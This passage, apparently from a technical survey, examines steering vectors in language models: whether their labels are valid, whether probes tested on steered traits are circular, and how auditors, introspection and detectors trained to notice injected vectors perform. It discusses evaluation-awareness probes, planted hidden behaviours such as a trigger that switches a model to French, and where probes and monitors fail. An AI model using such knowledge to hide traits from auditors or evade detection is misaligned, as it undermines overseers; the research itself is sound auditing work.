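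Gao and colleagues also identified the few directions that most affect the model's choice between answer letters, and split each vector into the part along those directions and the remainder. The part along those directions held only 15.4% of the squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect, while the remainder produced 1.0%. Removing the letter part did not make the vector follow the meaning any better, so an experimenter cannot count on fixing a faulty vector by removing the unwanted part afterwards.

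The fault is not universal. Vectors for judgements about everyday actions followed the meaning under every reassignment, and meaning had more effect than letters in Qwen, one of the four models, in a larger test that also varied the symbols and the order of the options. Swapping the options while building the contrast set, as in the invented case, is a sensible precaution. Taking activations before the model has seen any options is another, and it reduced the letter effect by 98.3%. Format also matters outside steering research. *Causality ≠ Invariance* reports that vectors extracted from open-ended prompts were nearly perpendicular to vectors for the same concept extracted from multiple-choice prompts.

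Researchers can also check a vector's label by breaking the vector into features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network trained to express activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary, and researchers can often describe what a feature responds to. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether a concept's feature is among the main components of its steering vector. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B, the concept's feature was in the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, a rate chance could explain. Features for formatting and syntax dominated instead.

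This is weaker evidence against the labels than the numbers make it appear. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) explains that a sparse autoencoder builds activations by adding features in positive amounts. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so it can contain negative amounts of a feature, which the autoencoder cannot represent. The paper also cites earlier work that found features of mixed relevance. A failure to find the concept may therefore be due to the autoencoder, and the experimenter should give more weight to tests of behaviour against competing traits.

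### Many vectors, similar behaviour

Even a vector with a well-tested label may not be the only one that produces the behaviour. *SteerCheck* measured how much the exact direction matters by comparing its anti-sycophancy vector with 960 other directions at one layer of Qwen3-14B. It scaled each direction until it changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. This is stricter than giving all the directions equal length, since vectors of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees.

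None of the 320 purely random directions matched the real vector's effect, but they averaged 26.5% of it. A random direction is as likely as its opposite, so if the effect were proportional to the added vector, the average would be about zero. The positive average suggests that disturbing the activations made the model less sycophantic whatever the direction.

A more demanding control keeps the contrast set but scrambles its labels. For each pair of texts, the researchers tossed a coin to decide which one counted as positive, then recomputed the vector. Four of 320 scrambled vectors beat the real one, enough to fail the threshold set in advance. But scrambling can leave much of the original direction in place. If all the pair differences share a large component, flipping their signs at random and averaging them leaves a random multiple of that component, and rescaling the result to full strength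 can restore it. A quarter of the scrambled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one, and the four that beat it had similarities between 0.80 and 0.93, which made them in effect near-copies of it.

Grouping all 960 directions by their similarity to the real vector gives this profile:

| Cosine similarity to v | Average effect, as a share of v's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
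| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |
| 1.00 (v itself) | 100% |

Directions with a similarity of 0.30 to v, which lie about 73 degrees away from it, had nearly three quarters of v's effect. The profile covers only one behaviour, one layer and one model, and the directions differed in more than their similarity to v. Still, it shows that a strong effect on behaviour is weak evidence that the experimenter chose the best direction for the trait.

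Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a stronger claim: infinitely many different vectors have the same effect, so behaviour can never identify the right one. Their proof begins with an approximation. For a small push, the model's output scores change almost in proportion to it:

output(h + αv) ≈ output(h) + αJv

The matrix J, called the Jacobian, records how much each output score changes when each activation number changes slightly. Now suppose that some vector v₀ has no effect on the outputs, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

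J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v + v₀ steers the model exactly as v does. The vectors with Jv₀ = 0 form the null space of J. If it contains anything besides zero, it contains infinitely many vectors, each of which gives another equivalent to v.

To test the idea, the researchers steered a Llama and a Qwen model towards five traits, such as politeness and truthfulness, with and without a random perpendicular vector added to v. They compared the results using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores. Values under 0.2 conventionally count as negligible. The mean d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. They also compared vectors made by two methods. In the most striking pair, for sentiment in Llama, the vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, but their effects differed by a Cohen's d of only 0.19.

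The algebra is correct, but it proves less than the title suggests. It holds for small pushes, and testbeds need pushes large enough to change behaviour visibly. J also differs from prompt to prompt, so a fixed v₀ would have to lie in the null space for every prompt, and each new prompt can rule out more candidates. Because a model has far more output scores than activation numbers, there may be no v₀ that meets this condition. Venkatesh and Kurapath infer a large null space from the fact that activations varied along only 57 to 63 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. But they used 200 prompts, which at one activation each could not have revealed more than 200 dimensions. Changes along a direction in which activations rarely vary may also still affect later layers, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not verify the link between low variation and the null space.

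A simpler explanation for the experiments is that the added vectors were short. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1, as they did, to the invented v, which has length 8, turns it by only seven degrees, so one would expect the behaviour to stay the same. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added perpendicular vectors as long as v, the output scores moved by 54–105% as much as v had moved them, so those vectors are not in the null space.

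The researchers reply that these additions changed the outputs only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector did. Geometry accounts for much of that difference, because replacing v with an unrelated vector of equal length moves the activation √2 times as far as adding one does. If no direction were special, the expected factor would be about 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. Qwen's factors were close to this, at 0.67 to 0.73. Only Llama's lower factors, 0.47 to 0.68, suggest an effect beyond geometry.

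A small Cohen's d between two steered models is also ambiguous, because it can occur when both vectors work equally well or when neither has much effect. When the vectors point in largely opposite directions, weak effects are the more likely explanation, at least if the linear approximation behind the proof holds. In another test across types of prompt, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which the researchers attributed to noisy classifiers.

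*SteerCheck* and Braun's seven prompt styles still support the more modest claim that clearly different vectors can produce similar behaviour. This limits what anyone can infer about v from answers alone, but it does not make the key's record of v uncertain, because the experimenter chose v. Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent when the outputs match, but at the steered layer h′ − h = αv, so anyone who can run the model with and without steering and read its activations there can recover the vector by subtraction.

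### Sufficient, but perhaps not necessary

Switching v off removes the extra safe choices, so adding v is sufficient to produce them in this model. This does not establish that the original model uses v's direction when making its own safe choices, or that a model trained to be risk-averse would use it.

To test whether a direction is necessary, the experimenter removes it. With u = v/‖v‖, the operation is

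h′ = h − (u·h)u

which deletes whatever the unsteered model had along v. If the model still takes the certain payment 30% of the time, it probably does not depend on that direction at that layer, although later layers may rebuild what the experimenter removed. If the rate falls, removing random directions in the same way will show whether the fall is specific to v.

Xu and Sun found that adding a direction to a model's activations had much less effect than instructing the model. For each dilemma, they took the difference between the model's activations under the Kantian and the utilitarian instruction, at the last token of the prompt, and added it to the uninstructed model. This recovered only about a tenth of the separation that the instructions produced. Replacing the last token's activations at every layer did no better. They conclude that an instruction acts through the activations at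 its own tokens, and that no single position summarises those activations.

Reading and steering may also work best at different layers. In Gilg et al.'s experiments on Gemma, the preference direction steered choices most strongly at layer 23, but the probe generalised best at layer 32. So a direction that detects a preference well need not come from the layer where the model makes its choice.

If the necessity test fails, the key is still right about the steered model, because the model's extra caution comes from v. But the failure weakens any claim that the testbed reproduces how models become cautious on their own.

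### The same vector under another persona

Experimenters usually compute and check a vector while the model acts as its default assistant, but users and auditors often ask it to adopt another persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that vectors for the same trait, such as assertiveness, differ when extracted under different personas, and that these differences correspond to how well steering and probes work.

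Gilg and colleagues show that the meaning of a direction can change with the model's persona. Under the default assistant, their preference probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below matched harmless ones. When a prompt gave the model an evil persona, the probe scored the harmful tasks 1.15 points above the harmless ones. The direction seems to represent what the current persona favours. Some of its meaning carries over, since the assistant's direction also steered the choices of six other personas. But on open-ended questions, adding the direction made the evil persona more evil and had no measurable effect on the default assistant's evilness.

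If an experimenter had labelled this vector "benevolent" because the assistant favours harmless tasks, the label would have been wrong once an auditor changed the system prompt. The model also matters. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that, for some traits, the standard recipe found no usable vector in a model, but a vector taken from a fine-tuned relative of that model worked.

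The invented model's 80% therefore describes the default assistant. If the experimenter asks the same model, with the same v, to play a daring trader, it might take the certain payment 40% of the time, or v might make the trader more daring. The experimenter needs to repeat the measurements under the roles auditors are likely to use, and record each result in the key with the system prompt that produced it.

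## Is it circular to test representation-based methods on steered traits?

Suppose a tester runs a probe for caution on the invented risk-averse model, and the probe finds the planted trait. A sceptic could reply that the experimenter had built this success in. The charge has three premises:

1. The experimenter defined the trait as a direction, v.
2. The tester's method looks for directions.
3. The tester and the experimenter got their directions from similar contrasting texts.

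If all three are true, the test mostly compares two estimates of the same direction, so it gives little reason to expect the method to find a trait that nobody defined as a direction.

Other fields have names for this mistake. Medical researchers call it incorporation bias when the test they are evaluating is part of the standard used to make the diagnosis. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that this makes the test look more accurate than it is. Researchers who reconstruct hidden objects from scattered waves call it an "inverse crime" to use the same mathematical model to simulate the data and to interpret them. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) traces the term to a textbook whose authors wanted the models for these two steps to have "no connection".

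### How much of the result is arithmetic

Let the probe's direction w have length 1. Steering changes the probe's score at the injection layer from w·h + b to

w·(h + αv) + b = (w·h + b) + α(w·v)

Every score therefore rises by α(w·v), which is α‖v‖ times the cosine similarity between w and v.

Testers often summarise a probe's accuracy by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen steered case scores higher than a randomly chosen unsteered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose the scores in both groups follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same standard deviation σ. The difference between a steered and an unsteered score then has mean α(w·v) and standard deviation √(σ² + σ²) = σ√2. The chance that this difference is positive is

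AUROC = Φ( α(w·v) / (σ√2) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) gives the general formula, which also allows the two groups to have different spreads.

In the invented model, α = 1, ‖v‖ = 8 and σ = 2, so the AUROC is Φ(2.83 × cosine). The last column below shows how many steered cases the probe catches when it falsely flags 1% of unsteered cases.

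| Cosine of w with v | Rise in score | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.0 | 0.998 | 95% |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 0.99 | 90% |
| 0.7 | 5.6 | 0.98 | 68% |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.80 | 13% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1% |

The experimenter can calculate every value in this table from v, w and σ before running the steered model. So the sceptic is right that testing a linear probe at the injection layer adds almost nothing beyond checking that activations are roughly Gaussian and that the code works.

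The cosine determines the AUROC only if activations vary equally in all directions, and real activations don't. Suppose v has a component of 7.75 along a noisy direction with a standard deviation of 8, and a component of 2 along a quiet direction with a standard deviation of 0.5. A probe that points exactly along v picks up most of the noise and has an AUROC of 0.77. A probe along the quiet direction has a cosine of only 0.25 with v, but its AUROC is 0.998. So to know how much of a score was built in, a tester has to measure the spread of activations along w as well as the cosine.

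Averaging a probe's scores over tokens also makes detection easier, because it reduces the noise but not the shift. With a cosine of 0.05, the AUROC in the invented model is 0.56 for a single token and 0.92 for the average of 100 tokens with independent noise. Tokens in the same answer are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller, but a nearly perpendicular probe can still detect a vector that the experimenter adds at every token.

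Comparing the steered model with the original makes the planted vector even easier to find. If both models process the same tokens, their computations are identical until the experimenter adds the vector, so subtracting the original's activations from the steered model's at that point leaves exactly αv. The tester needs only one token and no contrast set. Model-diffing methods, which look for what changed between a model and the one it came from, can therefore recover the planted vector by subtraction, though the tester still has to work out what v does. If each model writes its own answer instead, the texts differ, and the average difference in activations includes the effect of the texts as well as αv.

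### How far the premises hold

The experimenter defined v as a direction, but the answer key also includes behavior that nobody can calculate from v alone, such as a rise in the model's safe choices from 30% to 80%. A method that predicts this rise has passed a test whose answer was not in the definition. A direction is also a reasonable form for a planted trait. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) reviews the success of linear probes and linear interventions in many settings and tries to explain it from the transformer architecture.

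But some trained behaviours do not fit the pattern. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a trigger phrase that makes a model answer in French. In layers 17 to 26, linear probes for language could not detect the upcoming switch to French, although interventions showed that the trigger's signal was present. The paper suggests that the signal had moved into directions perpendicular to the usual difference between French and English, but it could not confirm this because that difference was poorly defined in many of those layers. Either way, a probe that worked on a steered preference for French could have missed this trained behaviour.

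A method that looks for directions will not necessarily find the planted one. Suppose the tester extracts a persona vector for caution inside the steered model, using the same texts as in the original. Because αv is present in both averages, it cancels:

mean(h_cautious + αv) − mean(h_bold + αv) = mean(h_cautious) − mean(h_bold)

At the injection layer, the tester gets the same vector from both models, so they can't detect the planted trait. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, fails for the same reason if the tester first subtracts the average activation. Only methods that compare the steered activations with a reference from outside the steered model can easily detect the constant shift.

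Some probes are built from the same kind of contrasting texts as steering vectors. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built its probe for whether a model thinks it is being tested by subtracting the average activations in deployment contexts from those in testing contexts. Persona vectors are computed the same way, so a vector planted from the same texts would have a cosine similarity of 1 with the probe.

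In other cases, the directions used to read a property are nearly orthogonal to those used to steer it. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, derived both from the same 1,255 questions about climate change and the same Llama model. They trained probes to recognise whether a question involved a value such as social justice. They computed the steering directions by subtracting the model's activations under a neutral prompt from those under a prompt to emphasise that value. The cosines between the probe and steering directions were only 0.01 to 0.09, perhaps because the probes' contrast concerns the topic of a question and the steering contrast concerns the model's stance. In the invented model, probes with cosines this low would have AUROCs of about 0.51 to 0.60.

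Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about places that do not exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". They built two directions that each separated fake entities from real ones almost perfectly, and a third that made the model refuse to answer. The two detection directions had cosines of 0.12 and −0.06 with the refusal direction, and 0.11 with each other. But they took the refusal direction from the model's output weights for words such as "No" and "cannot", so the result may not apply to persona vectors.

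*When and How Long?* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026) reports a larger gap in models that calculated the number of days between two dates. A probe read the dates from Gemma 2 2B's activations very accurately, but removing the probe's directions lowered the accuracy of the model's answers by only 0.6 percentage points. The researchers also trained four other directions to be the ones the answers depended on, and removing those lowered accuracy from 42% to zero. The angle between the two sets was 88 degrees, about what one would expect of random directions.

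For language, the directions that detect and steer the trait do coincide. In *Steering the Language Axis*, a direction found by PCA separated languages and also changed the language of the output. Because the overlap differs between traits, the tester has to measure it for each one. Where it is near zero, the probe will fail at the injection layer, as predictably as it succeeds in the cases the sceptic objects to.

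When overlap is high, the plant and the probe can also share a mistake. One possible mistake is the preference for certain answer labels that Gao and colleagues found in steering vectors, and that *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) also warns about. If the experimenter and the tester both use contrast data with this fault, the probe's result will match the answer key, but both will be wrong about the trait.

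For example, *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* found a set of directions that could steer wrong arithmetic predictions towards correct ones, and that therefore seemed to represent truth. On new examples, a probe on these directions perfectly predicted the model's answer but could not distinguish correct arithmetic from incorrect. A tester who found the same directions and also labelled them "truth" would have repeated the error, so the agreement would not have confirmed the label.

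### Steering Awareness, a measured case

*Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) measured how a detector's success depends on its similarity to the planted vectors. The study trained seven language models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations, so the detector was the steered model itself rather than a linear probe like the one in the formula above.

To make a vector for a concept, the researchers subtracted the model's average activation on 152 everyday words from its activation on "Tell me about" followed by the concept. They added the vector at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the layers, at six strengths from 0.5 to 16. The 500 training concepts ranged from animals to technical terms. The open-ended training questions came in four kinds:

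| Share | What the researchers added | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | A concept's vector | Report and name the concept |
| 25% | A concept's vector, while the prompt suggests another concept | Do not accept the suggested concept |
| 12.5% | A random vector of equal length | Report nothing |
| 12.5% | Nothing | Report nothing |

They trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. They also mixed in an equal number of ordinary instructions to preserve the models' other skills. Training took about four hours per model on one GPU.

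The researchers then tested the models on 121 new concepts. Qwen 2.5 32B named the right concept in 71.2% of steered trials and reported an injection in 95.5%, up from 7.9% before training. Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3%. No model raised a false alarm in the 125 clean trials, but this could easily happen even if the true rate were 2%. A separate test of token positions on Gemma 2 9B recorded false-alarm rates of 4–6%. Gemma also correctly ignored 94% of random vectors.

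The most relevant result for circularity comes from vectors that the researchers made in other ways, rescaled to the same length and added to Gemma:

| Method of making the vector | Cosine with the training recipe's vector | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | 1.000 | 89% |
| Difference of cluster centres | 0.913 | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 0.856 | 91% |
| Support vector machine | 0.799 | 89% |
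| Ridge regression | 0.699 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.287 | 1% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.241 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.002 | 0% |

Detection correlated with cosine at above 0.9. The detector had learned to recognise new concepts, but only when the vector pointed roughly where the training recipe would have put it. Using new concepts is therefore not enough to make a test independent. The training vectors were all made by subtracting the same 152-word average, and anything they share as a result would also be present in vectors made for new concepts by the same recipe.

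Some of the misses may have been reasonable, because the first principal component captures how activations vary across prompts about a concept, which may have little to do with the concept itself. We can count a miss against the detector only if we know that the vector makes the model think or talk about the concept.

The researchers explain the results with a formula for how detectable a vector is. They treat the activations as Gaussian around an average μ(x) that depends on the prompt x. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each activation number varies and how the numbers vary together. If the detector knows v, the most powerful test computes

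s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h′ − μ(x))

which compares the unexpected part of the activation with v and gives noisy directions less weight. Without steering, s has mean 0 and variance δ = vᵀΣ⁻¹v. With steering, the variance is the same and the mean is αδ. Dividing the gap between the means by the standard deviation gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = αδ / √δ = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

In the invented model, Σ has variance σ² = 4 in every direction, so the SNR is √(64/4) = 4. The general formula for linear scores in *ROC curve analysis for functional markers* (2024) implies that no linear detector can have an AUROC above Φ(SNR/√2). Here that limit is 0.998, which matches the first row of the invented table.

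The formula implies that detection should rise sharply once α passes a threshold. On Gemma, detection rose from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. The formula is also consistent with the invented table, where detection at a fixed false-alarm rate falls steeply as the cosine drops from 0.7 to 0.3.

Other models may detect vectors less linearly. If a linear detector responds to the difference between concepts A and B, it cannot also respond to the reverse difference. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 1,000 pairs of concepts that a model could detect when injected, and in 23.3% of the pairs, injecting either difference triggered detection. Cosine similarity to a single direction would not predict this model's reports.

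Training a model to detect steering also had harmful side effects. Gemma's score on school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, though weakening the LoRA additions by a tenth raised it to 33.2% without reducing detection. The five models tested for resistance became easier to steer towards wrong answers, by 4 to 25 percentage points. So the study shows that models can learn to detect steering, but a model trained this way would be a poor replacement for an ordinary chatbot.

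### Degrees of overlap

Testers do not have to choose between complete overlap and none. *AdjointFlow* (2026), a method for reconstructing objects from wave measurements, learned from data simulated at one level of numerical precision, and its developers then tested it on data simulated at lower levels. This varied the overlap between the training and test data in steps. For steered traits, the steps run roughly from most to least overlap:

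| The method uses | A pass means | A failure means |
|---|---|---|
| The same vector | The code works | A bug, or a dose too small for the noise |
| The same contrast texts, fitted differently | Two ways of fitting agree | The method weights the noise differently, or fits poorly |
| The same recipe with new texts | The direction does not depend on the particular texts | It does, or the method reads the wrong tokens |
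| A different recipe | Two routes lead to the same trait | The method is blind, or v is not how the model represents the trait |
| A later layer | The method picks up what the model does with v, or what remains of v | The layers in between have changed the signal beyond recognition |
| Behaviour only | The trait shows in the text | The text carries too little of the trait, or the method needs activations |

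The order is rough because the last two steps change where the method is applied, while the others change how the tester planted the trait. A tester can combine steps, for example by planting the trait with a new recipe and applying the method at a later layer.

If researchers use one vector both to detect a trait and to control it, they can appear to have discovered that the same direction does both. Galeone and his co-authors used one vector this way when they studied whether Gemma wrapped its output in formatting marks. The vector both detected and controlled the formatting, but a direction that they built separately from activations was nearly perpendicular to it.

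Using the same contrast texts does not guarantee a pass. In Fonseca Rivera and Africa's comparison, the direction found by linear discriminant analysis had a cosine of only 0.241 with the training recipe's vector, although both methods compared activations on a concept with activations on the same kind of baseline. Discriminant analysis multiplies the difference between the averages by Σ⁻¹, which turns it away from noisy directions. The cosine may therefore be low because the method corrects for noise, as the probe along the quiet direction did in the earlier example.

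Testing on new texts can at least rule out memorised examples as the reason a method succeeds. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts and tested it on four separate datasets. On one of six models, the probe was close to chance in most layers when it read the last token of the prompt, so the researchers also tried averaging over all tokens. A method can therefore fail on new texts because of a small choice, such as which tokens it reads.

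Reading a later layer makes the result harder to calculate in advance, but part of it is still arithmetic. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so αv remains in the stream after the injection. If the experimenter adds v at layer 15 and the tester reads layer 20, the difference on the same tokens is

h′₂₀ − h₂₀ = αv + Δ₁₆ + Δ₁₇ + Δ₁₈ + Δ₁₉ + Δ₂₀

where each Δ is the change that steering causes in one layer's output. The probe's score still rises by α(w·v), plus whatever the Δ terms contribute. Only the second part depends on what the model does with v.

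Fonseca Rivera and Africa measured how much the later layers of their trained Gemma model changed the signal. Across 18 new concepts, the cosine between the change in activations and a shared "detection" direction rose from about 0.2 at layer 28, where they injected the vector, to about 0.75 at layer 41, the last one they measured. At layer 41, the change had a cosine of only 0.44 with the original vector, so roughly a fifth of its squared length still lay along that vector. When they added the original vector directly at layer 41, skipping the layers in between, the model was hardly more likely to report an injection than with random noise.

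A probe that cannot detect v at layer 15 may therefore still detect v's effects in later layers. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found something similar in small models. Contributions perpendicular to the truth direction cannot change a reading along it in the same layer, but removing them from one layer made truth slightly harder to read in later layers, by 0.021 to 0.033 in three models.

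At the last step, the tester can give the steered model's answers to the unsteered model and read that model's activations, which do not contain the steering term αv. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) used this method for mathematical concepts. When the prompts did not mention a concept, steering moved its reading in the intended direction for 48 of 53 concepts in a 32-billion-parameter model and for 36 in a 7-billion-parameter model.

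Even this leaves some overlap, because the researchers took the reading with the concept's own vector. On texts about a narrower concept, steering towards the broader one raised the reading by 0.21 standard deviations, but a judge model rated the steered and unsteered texts the same in 95–98% of comparisons. The vector may have detected something too subtle for the judge, or something in the text other than the concept. A judge that does not use v is the better check on whether anyone could notice the trait.

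### Rankings that favour linear methods

Using steered models to rank methods introduces a less obvious bias. Under the Gaussian assumptions above, the best detector of a constant shift is linear, so a more flexible method, such as a small neural network, can at best match a good linear probe. With limited data it will probably do worse, because it has more parameters to fit. The ranking then partly reflects how the experimenter planted the trait.

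A trained trait could reverse the ranking. Suppose caution moved activations by +v in conversations about savings and by −v in conversations about business. Over an equal mix of the two, the average shift is zero, and a linear probe along v has an AUROC of 0.50. With the invented model's numbers, a detector that measures only the distance from the average has an AUROC above 0.99. Adding a constant vector can't create this pattern, so a testbed built that way would never reveal the second detector's advantage.

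Researchers who estimate the effects of medical and social programmes have seen the rankings of their methods change for such reasons. They often test methods on real records of people with simulated outcomes, so that they know the true effect for each person. *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (2021) found that some methods have a built-in advantage on these benchmarks because their assumptions match those of the simulation. *Position* (2025) describes an experiment in which making the simulated effect linear in one well-known benchmark considerably changed the ranking of the methods, even though the data about the people stayed the same. In *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (2026), some methods that did well on simulated outcomes were not among the best on real ones. The paper still recommends such benchmarks as stress tests, but says they are not enough for choosing a method.

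How much this matters for language models depends on how often their traits are non-linear, and the evidence on that is mixed. *PoolBench* (2026) compared linear probes with small neural networks on three language models. Both did well on the easy concepts and stayed near chance on the hard ones, so the networks' extra flexibility helped little. *SwordBench* (2026) found no significant difference between the better linear methods and non-linear ones on two image datasets.

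On the other side, *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) argues that a linear probe's accuracy depends on how curved the model's representation is, how many inputs carry the signal and how many examples the tester has. Adding the same vector everywhere does not change the curvature, so a steered testbed cannot show how a method copes with a trait that changes it. The bias from testing on steered traits is probably small for ordinary concepts that appear in the text. It could be larger for hidden dispositions, as the French trigger suggests, so a ranking on constant vectors alone is not enough to choose a method for finding them.

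Strongly planted traits can also hide real differences between methods. *SwordBench* left its synthetic data out of the comparison because the scores were all close to 1.0. *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking* (2018) advises against tests so easy that every method succeeds or so hard that none does. The experimenter can lower α until the methods' scores differ, though linear methods keep their advantage.

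### What a circular test can still measure

Wirgin defends the inverse crime with a simple example. An observer sends a wave at a flat mirror and tries to work out the mirror's position φ from the reflection, using exactly the model that simulated it. One would expect a perfect answer. But the reflection repeats as the mirror moves, so the equation has the solutions

φ + nπ/k

for every whole number n, where k depends on the frequency of the wave. The test uncovers infinitely many wrong answers that fit the data as well as the right one. It also points to a remedy, because only the true position stays the same when the observer changes the frequency. Researchers in medical imaging take a similar view. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, which deals with images made from electrical measurements on the body, calls a test with the same model a natural first step and recommends an independent model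 afterwards.

For steered traits, one such use is to check the scoring itself. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines the benchmarks that researchers use to compare sparse autoencoders, using synthetic data with known features. It includes a "perfect oracle" that contains the true features, and autoencoders damaged by randomising or shuffling their weights. The oracle is deliberately circular, so if a benchmark does not score it above the damaged versions, the benchmark is faulty. A tester can do the same by giving v itself to the scoring procedure as if a method had found it.

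Steering also helps establish the smallest shift an instrument can detect. To catch 90% of steered cases with 1% false alarms, a linear probe needs a rise in score of about 3.6 standard deviations, or 7.2 units in the invented model. This requires α = 1 if the cosine is 0.9, but α = 3 if it is 0.3, which is well into the range where the answers become garbled.

The limit of 7.2 units applies to any cause that moves all scores equally, including training, as long as the noise stays the same. But the tester cannot learn from steering how far a trained trait would move the scores. For a linear probe at the injection layer, the tester could calculate the limit without a steered model. Steered models are more useful for instruments whose response nobody can calculate, such as a second language model that describes activations in words.

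A failure can be more informative than a pass. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests sparse autoencoders on synthetic activations built from known directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound, because an autoencoder that fails when features really are directions has "little hope" on a real language model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found such failures using 3,200 known directions mixed in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Three kinds of autoencoder reproduced 67–73% of the variation in the data but recovered almost none of the directions. A fourth kind recovered nearly all of them in one of the two settings, so the task was possible in that setting.

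These failures count against the methods because the researchers designed the autoencoders to find exactly this kind of direction. A probe's failure on a steered model is sometimes weaker evidence. If the probe's cosine with v is near zero, adding v barely changes the probe's score at the injection layer, so its AUROC there will be about 0.50, and the probe might still detect a trained form of the trait. The failure is more serious if v clearly changes the model's behaviour and the probe also misses the effects in later layers and in the text.

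## Which methods can a steered testbed test fairly?

The circularity objection applies to methods that read directions from activations. An auditor can also talk to the model, ask it about itself, have a second model describe its activations, or compare it with the model it came from. Steered models are better tests of some of these methods than of others, and researchers have already used known vectors to score several of them.

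### Behavioural audits and questionnaires

A steered testbed can test conversational audits fairly, as long as the auditor cannot recognise the steered copies by their garbled or rambling answers. The auditor sees only the model's text, so it cannot succeed just by using a vector that points the same way as the steering vector.

Researchers often test auditors and their tools with auditing games. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes games in which an auditing agent tries to uncover a hidden behaviour in a model, and a tool is judged by how much it helps the agent. Researchers most commonly fine-tune the behaviour into the model. A brief search found no published auditing benchmark that plants its hidden behaviours by steering.

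In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues let the auditing agent steer the model by adding a vector at every token at layer 40, then compare the steered and unsteered answers. On a steered testbed, this tool could interfere with the planted trait. If the agent adds a vector u with strength β at the planted layer, the activations become h + αv + βu, and a u that points away from the planted vector v would weaken the trait the agent is looking for.

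Questionnaires are harder to test, because their results depend heavily on where the experimenter adds the vector. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, made Llama 3.1 8B express emotions such as anger and joy. They asked the model to pick its current emotion from a list, and had GPT-4o label the emotion in its open-ended answers. Some of their results were:

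| How they induced the emotion | Open-ended answers show it | Model picks it from the list | Fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 74.6% | 100% | 4.9 |
| Vector at every layer | 72.7% | 1.7% | 4.5 |
| Stronger vector at every layer | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 |
| Vector at layers 16 and 17 | 74.5% | 98.6% | 4.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 |

Four of these models expressed the emotion about equally often in open-ended answers, but their questionnaire scores ranged from almost zero to 100%. The vectors came from different texts and went into different layers, so placement may not explain the whole difference. A tester who used only the model steered at every layer would conclude that the questionnaire hardly works, while one who used only the model steered at layers 16 and 17 would conclude that it is nearly perfect. Neither result would have predicted the fine-tuned model's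 score.

### The model's own reports

Lindsey's concept-injection experiments are the best-known use of injected vectors as ground truth. Lindsey told Claude in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one. To make a vector for each of 50 randomly chosen words, Lindsey took the activations on a request to talk about that word and subtracted the average activations for other words. The injection began just before the question and continued through the answer.

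Another Claude model judged the answers. To pass, an answer had to be coherent, report an injected thought, name the right concept, and report the thought before mentioning the concept. Without the last condition, a model could pass by first writing about oceans and then inferring from its own text that someone had injected "ocean".

Claude Opus 4.1's success rate of about 20% counts only answers that met all these conditions. The model raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also reports moderate detection and no false alarms across varied prompts. To check that the vectors did not simply make Claude say yes, Lindsey injected them during unrelated questions that Claude normally answers with no, and the rate of yes answers did not rise.

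Detecting an injection is easier than identifying it. Opus 4.1 noticed 9 of 100 random vectors, although Lindsey had to scale them to the length of a concept vector at four times the usual strength. The words it gave for them, such as "mirror" and "water", followed no clear pattern. The explanation in the prompt also helped. When Lindsey asked only whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had recognised the injected concept.

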